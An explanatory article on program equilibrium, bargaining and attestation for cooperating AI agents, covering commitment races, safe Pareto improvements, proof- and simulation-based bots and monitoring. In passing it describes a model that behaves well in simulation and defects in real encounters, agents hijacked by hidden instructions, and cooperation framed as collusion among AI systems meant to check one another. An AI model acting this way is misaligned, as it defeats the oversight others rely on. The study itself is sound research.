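Program Z is an obvious compromise in this game. If X replaced Z, A's owner would gain a third of a point and B's owner would lose a whole point, so Z has the higher total. But some games have no such program. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a dispute over something indivisible, such as custody of a child. The parent who gets custody earns 3 points and the other earns 2, but if both insist or both yield, each gets nothing.

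The parents could sign a contract to decide custody by a coin toss, which would give each an expected 2.5. Or each could submit a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope, with custody going to one parent if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. A parent who picks at random then expects 2.5 whatever the other does. Enclaves could do the same by exchanging hashes of their numbers before revealing them. But both sides must still agree to use the lottery, and a parent who expects to win by insisting may refuse.

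### Rules for a fair division

The owners could instead adopt a general rule for dividing gains and build the program it selects. Suppose B's disk is larger, so A's owner gains 5 points instead of 3 when B cooperates. Mutual cooperation then gives A's owner 4 points and B's owner 2. Three well-known rules select different programs, although A always cooperates in all of them.

| Rule | B cooperates | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
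|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: maximise the product of the two gains | Always | 4 | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: give each the same share of the most it could hope for | 90% of the time | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Equal gains | 67% of the time | 2.33 | 2.33 |

All three measure gains from the payoffs without a deal, which are 0 here. The best individually rational payoff is 4.67 for A's owner and 2.8 for B's, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each owner 75% of their best.

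John Nash's rule, from 1950, gives the same result whatever units each side uses to measure its payoff, which is useful when the owners have no common scale. The equal-gains rule requires a common scale but is easy to explain. Under Nash's rule, a party can lose when better deals become available to it. The rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975 prevents this.

In the original game, all three rules select Z. In the unequal game, A's owner might build Nash's program while B's owner builds the equal one. Both owners want a fair deal, but each earns 0 because their programs don't match.

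Stastny and colleagues showed in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that learning agents can fail in the same way. Agents trained to pursue different notions of fairness often failed to cooperate in unequal games. Agents that could adapt to a partner's notion cooperated more but were also easier to exploit. In the example above, if A's program accepted all three divisions, B's owner would choose the equal one, and A's owner would earn 2.33 instead of 4.

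A registry could settle the matter by naming a default program, but its operator would then choose the terms for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a similar problem, in which someone chooses the game others will play and wants to favour one player or the group as a whole. When the games have several equilibria, it is unclear how to judge which game would do this.

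### Committing first

A's owner could try to get better terms by moving first. Suppose it launches X and sends B's owner the attestation. If B's owner believes that A will never run anything else, it submits X, because X earns it 1 and any other program earns it 0. By the same reasoning, A's owner could demand more, with a program that gives A's owner 2.63 and B's owner 0.1.

Attestation alone does not make this commitment credible. It proves that A is running X now, but A's owner could stop the enclave and launch Z if B's owner refused. The commitment is stronger if the key to A's disk is sealed to X's measurement, so that no other program can open the disk. A's owner then cannot switch to Z without losing the data on the disk.

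The danger is that both owners do this. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo warned that agents may rush to commit before others do, without thinking their commitments through. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit during that delay, and their demands would then add up to 120%. If A's and B's owners sealed their disk keys to X and Y, they would earn 0 in every future encounter.

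Each AI could add an exception that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment. However, the other could exploit this by making a high demand to trigger the exception. An AI that foresees this may keep its commitment unconditional.

The second mover can also commit to refusing a bad offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, point to experiments with the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the second player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost any amount, but people often settle on an equal split. They may resist unfair offers out of anger or to build a reputation for refusing them.

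B's owner could build in this resistance by running a program that rejects anything below 2 points. If B's owner refuses X with probability r, committing to X earns A's owner 2.33(1 − r) on average, compared with 2 from agreeing on Z. A's owner therefore does better by committing only if r is below one-seventh, or about 14%.

### Making failure less costly

Owners who cannot agree on terms may still be able to agree to change what happens when they fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before.

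Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 conference version of the paper illustrates this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send the army. If only one country sends its army, it gains 5 points and the other loses 5, so both delegates send their armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a ruinous war.

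The countries do not know how their delegates will bargain, but they can still instruct the delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat two competing demands as if they led to war.

| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates are told to assume without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
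| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The result is the same in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the countries each get 1 point instead of going to war.

This guarantee rests on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions does not affect how they play. Second, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The guarantee does not require the countries to estimate how likely war is.

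Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, one could send its army against an unarmed rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the arrangement is a program equilibrium if ordinary delegation would give each player at least its minimax payoff.

A's and B's owners could do the same with X and Y. Suppose they leave the choice to negotiators, who by default would each submit their favourite 70% of the time. The owners agree that the agents will run Z if the negotiators pick different programs, but the negotiators must act as if a mismatch still paid 0. The negotiators would still pick the same program 42% of the time, and each owner would earn 2 instead of 0 in the other 58% of cases. Each owner's average would rise from 0.7 to 1.86.

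If the negotiators took the true payoffs into account, both would insist on their favourites, and each owner would always earn 2. This is better on average but not a safe improvement, because an owner whose negotiator would have won 2.33 would get only 2. An owner confident of winning might therefore reject Z but accept the safe arrangement, which never leaves a winner worse off.

For the same reason, a safe improvement cannot always reach the best average result. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates might settle on 4 points for either player and 0 for the other. Both players might prefer a guaranteed 3 each, but no safe improvement can give them this, because it would take a point from whoever would have won 4.

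The owners also have to choose among safe improvements. Suppose the two countries had another unarmed option, under which the first country would get the desert if both demanded it. Either arrangement would prevent a war, but each country would prefer a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player can still benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the other demands, provided no further safe improvement is possible.

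Some of these agreements may not require reading code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe improvements based on promises whose breach the other players can detect by watching the game. One such promise is "disarmament", in which a player promises not to take certain actions. Agents without enclaves could also make such promises, but in a one-shot game the victim of a breach would need some way to punish it afterwards.

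### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider owners who can't or won't estimate how their delegates will play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether owners who do estimate this would also choose safe improvements. They define a safe improvement as a change to both players' programs that never leaves either player worse off, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes makes at least one better off.

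In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal may be so confident the other will give way that it submits a program that always demands its own favourite slot, in which case the meeting never happens.

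A renegotiating program keeps its original demand but adds a second chance:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its original program, called the default.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals are the same, the programs carry them out. Otherwise they play the default outcome.

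In the meeting example, both programs could propose slot 3, so that each principal would earn 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its program, provided the principal is certain that other programs won't punish the addition. The program makes the same demand as before, and renegotiation changes the outcome only when doing so hurts neither side.

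If the proposals must be identical, the owners can disagree about them just as they disagreed about the original programs. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other.

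DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, owners have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example this floor is 1, the payoff from giving in completely. An owner can safely offer the other side this much, because the other side could already get it by giving in. They also show that owners may have no incentive to guarantee more than this floor.

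How useful the floor is depends on which deals the owners consider. If A's and B's owners consider only X, Y and the efficient programs between them, each is guaranteed 1 point, more than the 0.7 it expected when both submitted programs blindly. But if they consider every division that the folk theorem allows, the worst efficient deal for each owner gives that owner 0 points, no better than a mismatch. The owners would first have to rule out the most one-sided deals for the guarantee to help.

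The proof also assumes that the owners know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may hold without simultaneous submission. It has also found a flaw in the version with sets, which makes the fallback offer even to a program that bargains more aggressively, so an opponent has little to lose by raising its demands. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the group has not yet confirmed that formally.

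Owners may also demand more from the start if they expect failed bargaining to do little damage. In one of the group's examples, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart accepts the safe arrangement, so accepting does not raise the demand. But the agent would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether a counterpart should insist on comparing the agent's demand with what it demands after a refusal or with what it would have demanded had it foreseen the refusal.

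Renegotiation allows the agents' demands to differ, but the agents must still recognise a common structure. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can determine from the other's code whether it follows the renegotiation template. Building different demands into the code would give the agents different measurements. The owners could avoid this by both running the same measured program, which would load each owner's demands and acceptable outcomes as attested data that the other agent can read. The allowlist would then need only one entry, though the owners would have to agree on the program.

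They must also use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language, since neither side has a stake in which rule they use. Owners can adjust their sets to get the same outcome under a different rule. Agreeing on a rule is therefore easier than choosing between X and Y, but agents with different rules may still try to carry out different deals.

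### Every update reopens the bargain

Even if A's and B's owners settle on Z, they may have to bargain again when Z needs a patch. Both owners must approve the new measurement, and either can refuse unless the terms also change. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The folk theorem does not cover this problem because the theorem concerns a single choice of programs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a fuller theory of commitment should be dynamic, with players committing gradually.

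Suppose a flaw in Z exposes some of A's data and lowers the payoff to A's owner by 1 point per encounter, but doesn't harm B's owner. A patch would restore the original payoffs. B's owner offers to approve it only if the new version also lets B refuse access in one encounter out of six.

| Version | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Z with the flaw | 1 | 2 |
| Patched, same terms | 2 | 2 |
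| Patched, B's terms | 1.5 | 2.17 |
| No cooperation | 0 | 0 |

A's owner does better to accept, because 1.5 is more than the 1 it earns now. It could threaten to stop cooperating altogether, and B's owner would then lose 2 points per encounter. But A's owner would also lose the point it still earns, so B's owner may not believe the threat.

Nash's rule does not protect A's owner either. If the owners measure their gains relative to the flawed version they now run, the rule selects the terms that B's owner demanded. Under those terms, A's owner gains 0.5 and B's owner gains 0.17, and no other division gives a larger product of gains.

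B's owner has a strong position because it loses nothing by waiting. If the flaw instead made each owner lose half a point per encounter, B's owner would lose 5 points by holding out for ten encounters and would need 30 encounters on the better terms to recover them. In a larger group, voting rules for updates can prevent a single owner from blocking a patch, but a majority could use the same tactic against a minority.

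The owners can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that security patches must not change the terms. For example, they could put the terms in a separate file, require every version to include that file's hash, and let a neutral approver accept patches without either owner's consent. The approver would still have to read each patch, because a change elsewhere in the program could affect how the terms are applied.

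The best time to adopt this rule is before anyone knows whom the next flaw will hurt. If each owner is equally likely to be the victim, and the unharmed owner would hold out as in the example, then without the rule each expects an average of 1.83 points after a patch. With the rule, each expects 2, so both gain by adopting it. Once the flaw is known, B's owner would lose 0.17 points per encounter by agreeing to the rule, and so has reason to refuse.

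## Can agents match on behaviour instead of exact code?

Most patches do not change whether an agent cooperates, but a measurement allowlist requires somebody to approve each one as a new program. If agent A could check what agent B does instead of which file it runs, B's owner could install a harmless patch without asking anyone. Researchers in computer security and game theory have studied this problem in different ways.

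### Attesting to properties

In security, the idea of matching on behaviour dates from 2004. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, called existing attestation methods static, inexpressive and incompatible with the variety of software on real networks. Bechtold (2005), in a blog post of the same title about their work, argued that a verifier should check whether a program behaves maliciously rather than which program it is.

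Their method puts a measured layer between the hardware and the agent:

1. The hardware measures a virtual machine for a programming language such as Java and attests to it in the usual way.
2. The virtual machine loads the agent's program in a form that it can analyse.
3. It checks or enforces a property, for example that data from a certain file never reaches the network.
4. It reports the result to the other party.

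The other party's allowlist has to include only the virtual machine's measurement, so the program running on it can change as long as it still has the property. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and used it for a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing application.

Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation in the same year. They objected that lists of hashes make updates difficult and let a company shut out rival software that would serve just as well. In their approach, a trusted certifier examines a program and signs a statement that software with that program's measurement has a certain property. B can then prove that it has the property without A needing to know every acceptable hash.

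The hardware still measures B, because otherwise B's owner could show a certificate for one program and run another. After a patch, the certifier has to examine B again, but B's partners don't have to do anything. The certifier's role resembles that of the auditors in Apache Teaclave, except that the certificate specifies what the certifier found.

### Replacing the certifier with a check

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AGORA*, rely less on the certifier's judgement. Their system checks whether an enclave program obeys a written policy. One policy confines the program to a sandbox, a region of memory outside which it may not read or write. Suppose an instruction writes to the address base + x + 28, and the sandbox covers the 8 gigabytes that start at the base. The check works like this:

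1. An analysis program, which nobody has to trust, submits an assertion that x is below 4 megabytes at this point, because an earlier instruction skips the write if x is larger.
2. A small verifier inside an enclave tests the assertion against the program's instructions.
3. The verifier writes down what remains to be shown, namely that the address lies inside the sandbox whenever the assertion is true.
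4. A solver searches for values that would make this false. If none exist, the write is safe.

A mistaken or malicious analysis program does no harm, because the verifier rejects its false assertions. The verifier has only about 5,100 lines of code, excluding libraries.

Solvers are much larger. Z3, a widely used one, has 532,000 lines, and researchers have found solvers that gave wrong answers. It is easy to check a counterexample that a solver finds but hard to check a report that none exists. Chen and colleagues therefore offer payments for solving these problems and mix in others whose counterexamples they already know. A participant who skips the work will probably miss one of these counterexamples and be caught.

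Confidence that a function has no bug grows as more people look and find none. If 70% of the "no bug" reports come from different solving methods, 21 reports on a function give a better than 99% chance that at least ten methods have examined it. These reports are strong evidence that the function has no bug, but not proof. The researchers have built only part of the payment system.

A check on behaviour can also reject safe software. About 70 functions in one test program failed the sandbox check, mainly because the analysis did not fully model some instructions. No algorithm can correctly answer every question about what programs do, so a checker must either limit which properties it checks or reject some safe programs.

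Chen and colleagues tested the sandbox policy and a defence against one hardware attack, neither of which concerns cooperation. For the disk-space agents, someone would have to write a policy such as "the program opens the disk whenever the partner passes its check".

### Cooperating on a proof

Game theorists have studied programs that look for this kind of guarantee themselves. Such a program reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call their version FairBot. Critch's version, which limits the length of the search, is usually called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

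DupocBot never cooperates with a defector if its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 resolves this. Suppose a proof system can show that a statement would be true if the system had a proof of it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Barasz and colleagues apply this to two separately written programs, A and B:

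1. If "B cooperates" is provable, A finds the proof and cooperates. If "A cooperates" is provable, B does the same.
2. A proof of the joint statement "A and B both cooperate" would contain a proof of each half.
3. The joint statement would therefore be true if it were provable, and the proof system can establish this just by reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the joint statement is provable.
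5. Each program finds its half of the proof, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact text of the programs. They can be written in different programming languages, and adding a comment to one, which stops Critch's clique-bots from cooperating, makes no difference here. Critch showed that the result also holds when the programs look only for proofs up to a certain length, if that length is large enough.

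Small changes to the rule have surprising effects. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous, because the statement that both will defect is now self-fulfilling.

Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by proving what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, and a valid proof stays valid after the swap, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates when its opponent defects, so it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1.

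They also corrected a published claim about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and two co-authors had stated that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone. The implication is another statement that makes itself true, because if the program finds a proof of it, the program defects, which makes the condition "if I cooperate" false and the implication automatically true. An owner who approved programs from one-line descriptions of their behaviour could easily make the same mistake.

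The search is also impractical. Although it is finite, there are far too many possible proofs for a computer to go through, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind their results in about two months.

Owners might avoid the search by supplying proofs themselves. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, the producer of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

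### Running the other program

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action instead of looking for proofs.

If two of these bots meet, the one being simulated may start a simulation of its own, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends after an average of 1/ε programs, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so they all cooperate.

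The bot gives a little away to defectors. Suppose its opponent cooperates with probability p. The bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent's average payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

The opponent's expected payoff rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. When ε is 0.1, an opponent that always defects earns 0.3 on average and the bot loses 0.1. The same opponent would earn 0 against a clique-bot.

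Games with three or more players are harder. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains that a bot which simulates two opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations, each of which does the same. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but if that opponent defects, the bot can't tell whether the opponent defected first or was punishing someone else.

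The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation to run. The programs can then sustain any division of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, they cannot sustain some of these divisions.

The paper illustrates this with three pirates who share 30 pieces of gold. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects gets 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, the other programs will each detect this in simulation at most 3/4 of the time. They do so independently, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The defector averages at least 10.66 pieces, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium.

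The Prisoner's Dilemma used here avoids this limit because its payoffs are additive. Each agent gains 3 when its partner cooperates and loses 1 for cooperating itself. The paper proves that games of this type don't need shared random numbers.

### Which designs cooperate with each other

If owners chose different behavioural programs, they could end up as divided as owners of different clique-bots. Oesterheld examined four designs to find out.

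| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| DupocBot | It can prove that the opponent will cooperate |
| CIMCIC | It can prove that the opponent will cooperate if it does |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector |
| ε-grounded Fair Bot | With probability ε, or if the simulated opponent cooperates |

Any two of these cooperate, and each such pair is an equilibrium. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with the others because it copies its opponent, so playing against it is like playing against oneself. Only the clique-bot does not cooperate with the rest.

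PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, which lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with a constant defector at least occasionally, so PrudentBot can't require its opponent to defect every time. If ε is 0.1, the defection rate it requires can be no higher than 90%. If it requires 95%, it defects, and the Fair Bot cooperates with it only one time in ten.

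These results assume that proofs can be any length. When Duclaux and colleagues gave PrudentBot and its opponents the same limit on proof length, they could not determine whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC or even a copy of itself. The answer depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof has to be to show that no shorter proof contains a contradiction.

### Cooperating with similar programs

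Agents could also cooperate if their programs are similar enough. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies games in which, according to Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives only one number, which measures how much it differs from its opponent. The program uses this number to set its probability of cooperating.

Cooperation can be stable even when the measurement is noisy. Suppose each program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than its limit. The measured difference is the gap between the two programs' limits plus a uniformly random error between 0 and 1. If both limits are 1, both agents always cooperate and each owner earns 2.

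Now A's owner lowers A's limit to 0.9 to defect more often. This adds 0.1 to the measured difference, so B cooperates only 90% of the time. A's cooperation falls to 80%, because its limit is lower and the difference is larger. A's owner earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than before.

The result depends on how well the measurement reflects behaviour. If it registered A's change of 0.1 as only 0.02, B would cooperate 98% of the time and A 88%, and A's owner would earn 2.06. In this example, A's owner gains from cheating whenever the measurement registers less than half of the change. A comparison of program text could easily miss more than half of a change in behaviour, because changing one letter in a clique-bot can turn it into a defector.

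### Eight programs in a population

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published simulations of how such programs would spread, using the same payoffs as here. Their main library has eight programs, none of them a clique-bot.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot |
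| OBot | The opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its moves |
| DupocBot | It finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | It finds no proof that the opponent will defect |

They found 21 basic equilibria, and all the others are mixtures of these. In 16 of the basic equilibria both players always cooperate, and in four both always defect. In the last, the players choose at random among three programs, both cooperate 61% of the time, and each earns 1.5 on average.

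DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least one-ninth. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can also appear, but they depend on DupocBot for protection. DefectBot would exploit a population of CooperateBots, and OBot would exploit a population of TitForTatBots.

The researchers then started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs and let the more successful programs spread. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived every time, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

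Adding two hostile programs reduced this to 97.5%. One of them cooperates with every program except those whose code is exactly DupocBot's, so it gives points to defectors and withholds them from DupocBot. Adding CIMCIC and one other proof-based program as well made every population cooperate again. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but the hostile program does not recognise its code. Having programs with the same behaviour but different code protected the cooperators from an opponent that targets one exact program, a defence that clique-bots cannot use.

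We can't conclude from these results whether behavioural matching would beat code matching, because no program in the library matches on its own code. A clique-bot and a DupocBot would defect against each other, so whichever was more common would have an advantage. The outcomes for two pairs of programs also depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. If its answer is the opposite of what the researchers assumed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation instead of 100%.

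### How much agents need to know

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs that receive only a hint about their opponent's identity. Two quantities matter:

- Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about which of the eight programs the opponent is running that the hint removes on average. At 0 the hint is useless, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly.
- Caution is the probability that a program must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it actually cooperates.

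Suppose a hint gives a 60% probability that the opponent is DupocBot, 30% that it is TitForTatBot and 10% that it is DefectBot. For a program that would cooperate with DupocBot and TitForTatBot, the probability of an acceptable opponent is 90%. The program cooperates if its caution is 0.9 or lower, and defects if its caution is 1.

Behavioural hints point towards programs that make similar moves, and syntactic hints towards those with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

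| Caution | Behavioural hints | Syntactic hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. Information about behaviour was more useful than information about code only for the more cautious programs, those with a caution of 0.8 or 0.9. Programs with a caution of 1 had to identify the other program exactly, as a clique-bot does.

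The lowest thresholds are very small. Identifying one of eight programs takes three yes-or-no questions, and a transparency of 0.14 provides less than half the information of one answer. The researchers regard this as a warning because they are interested in cooperation as collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

However, the thresholds apply to a fixed list of eight programs, none of which is a defector designed to resemble DupocBot. Real owners could write such a defector, and if the hint could not distinguish it from DupocBot, cooperation would fail for the same reason that it fails with an unmeasured prompt. The clear thresholds also depend on the researchers' assumption about proof lengths.

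### What anyone can certify about an AI agent

The programs in these studies are a few lines long, but an AI agent's choices come from a neural network with billions of numbers. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible.

Simulation works on programs that nobody understands, but A would need B's complete model and prompt, which B's owner may want to keep secret. A would also have to reproduce anything B gets from outside services. With ε at 0.1, each decision would require a chain of ten model runs on average. If B's model could tell a simulation from a real encounter, it could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real encounter.

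Recent work has tried to certify an agent's observed behaviour. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, monitor AI agents on shared supercomputers in case an attacker hijacks one with hidden instructions. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. Software on the machine records the agent's actions and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and can slow down, suspend or stop the agent.

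The system detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues tried, typically within about half a second, and raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows. They point out that its guarantee is only as strong as the profile, because the agent can do anything the profile doesn't mention.

The system is less suitable for rivals because it relies on the defender controlling the computers and the monitoring software, whereas B's owner controls B's machine. The monitor would therefore have to run somewhere that B's owner could not tamper with, and A would have to verify the monitor's code.

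The system also detects a violation only after it has begun. In the tests, between 50 and 519 bytes typically escaped before detection. Encryption keys are commonly 32 bytes long, so even a 50-byte leak could have exposed a disk's key. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the report would arrive after A had cooperated. It would be more useful in a long collaboration, where A could stop cooperating after the first violation.

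A more promising approach today is to certify only the few lines of ordinary code that control access to the disk, as with the wrapper that opens the disk without consulting its model. The owner could then retrain or replace the model, as long as the model cannot alter or bypass this code. This approach would not certify cooperation that depends on the model's own judgements.

### One patch under each approach

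Suppose B's owner releases a patch that speeds up B's file search without changing its cooperation rule. A malicious owner might release a patch that looks similar but makes B always refuse access. The table shows how A would respond to each patch. In the similarity test, both agents start with a limit of 1, and each patch adds 0.05 to the measured difference.

| What A checks | Harmless patch | Malicious patch |
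|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | A defects until its owner approves the new hash | A defects |
| Certified property | A cooperates once the certifier has signed again | A defects if the certifier notices the change |
| Code verifier | A cooperates if the new code passes | A defects if the policy covers access to the disk |
| Proof of cooperation | A cooperates if it finds or receives a proof for the new code | A defects, since no proof exists |
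| Simulation, ε = 0.1 | A cooperates immediately | A cooperates 10% of the time, so A earns −0.1 and B earns 0.3 |
| Similarity | Both cooperate 95% of the time and earn 1.9 each | A cooperates 95% of the time, so A earns −0.95 and B earns 2.85 |
| Observed actions | A keeps cooperating | A cooperates until a report shows the refusal |

A proof best combines safety and flexibility, but it is also the hardest to obtain for a real agent. Matching on similarity accepts malicious patches along with harmless ones, because the measurement does not distinguish between them.

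### The checker is also a standard

All these methods require the parties to agree on something. Semantic attestation needs a common virtual machine, and property-based attestation needs a certifier and a list of properties. Similarity needs a common way to measure differences, and a simulating agent must be able to run its opponent's program correctly. Barasz and colleagues show that two proof-based programs can use different proof systems, even ones that contradict each other, but both systems must be able to prove everything in some shared core.

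The shared part must be measured too, or B's owner could run a checker that approves everything. A still has to verify an exact hash, but only of a small checker that rarely changes. Suppose ten owners each run a different program and patch it every month. Exact matching produces 120 new measurements a year for the others to approve. If the owners rely on a common checker that changes twice a year, they have only two to approve.

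A flaw in the verifier would do more damage than a mistaken entry on an allowlist, because it could admit defectors in all ten programs at once. Updating the verifier also brings back the problem of mixed versions. Each agent would have to attest to its verifier's version and refuse agents running a different one, which makes the agents clique-bots with respect to the verifier.

The list of properties also affects how much the programs cooperate. Suppose the owners accept any program that opens its disk in at least two-thirds of encounters. An owner loses a point each time their program cooperates, so each will choose a program that only just meets the requirement. Each then earns 3 × 2/3 − 2/3 = 1.33 points on average, instead of the 2 they would earn if both always cooperated. Exact matching prevents this because neither owner can change the program alone. A behavioural standard has to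 specify every kind of cooperation that matters to the owners, since each gains by doing less wherever the standard allows it.
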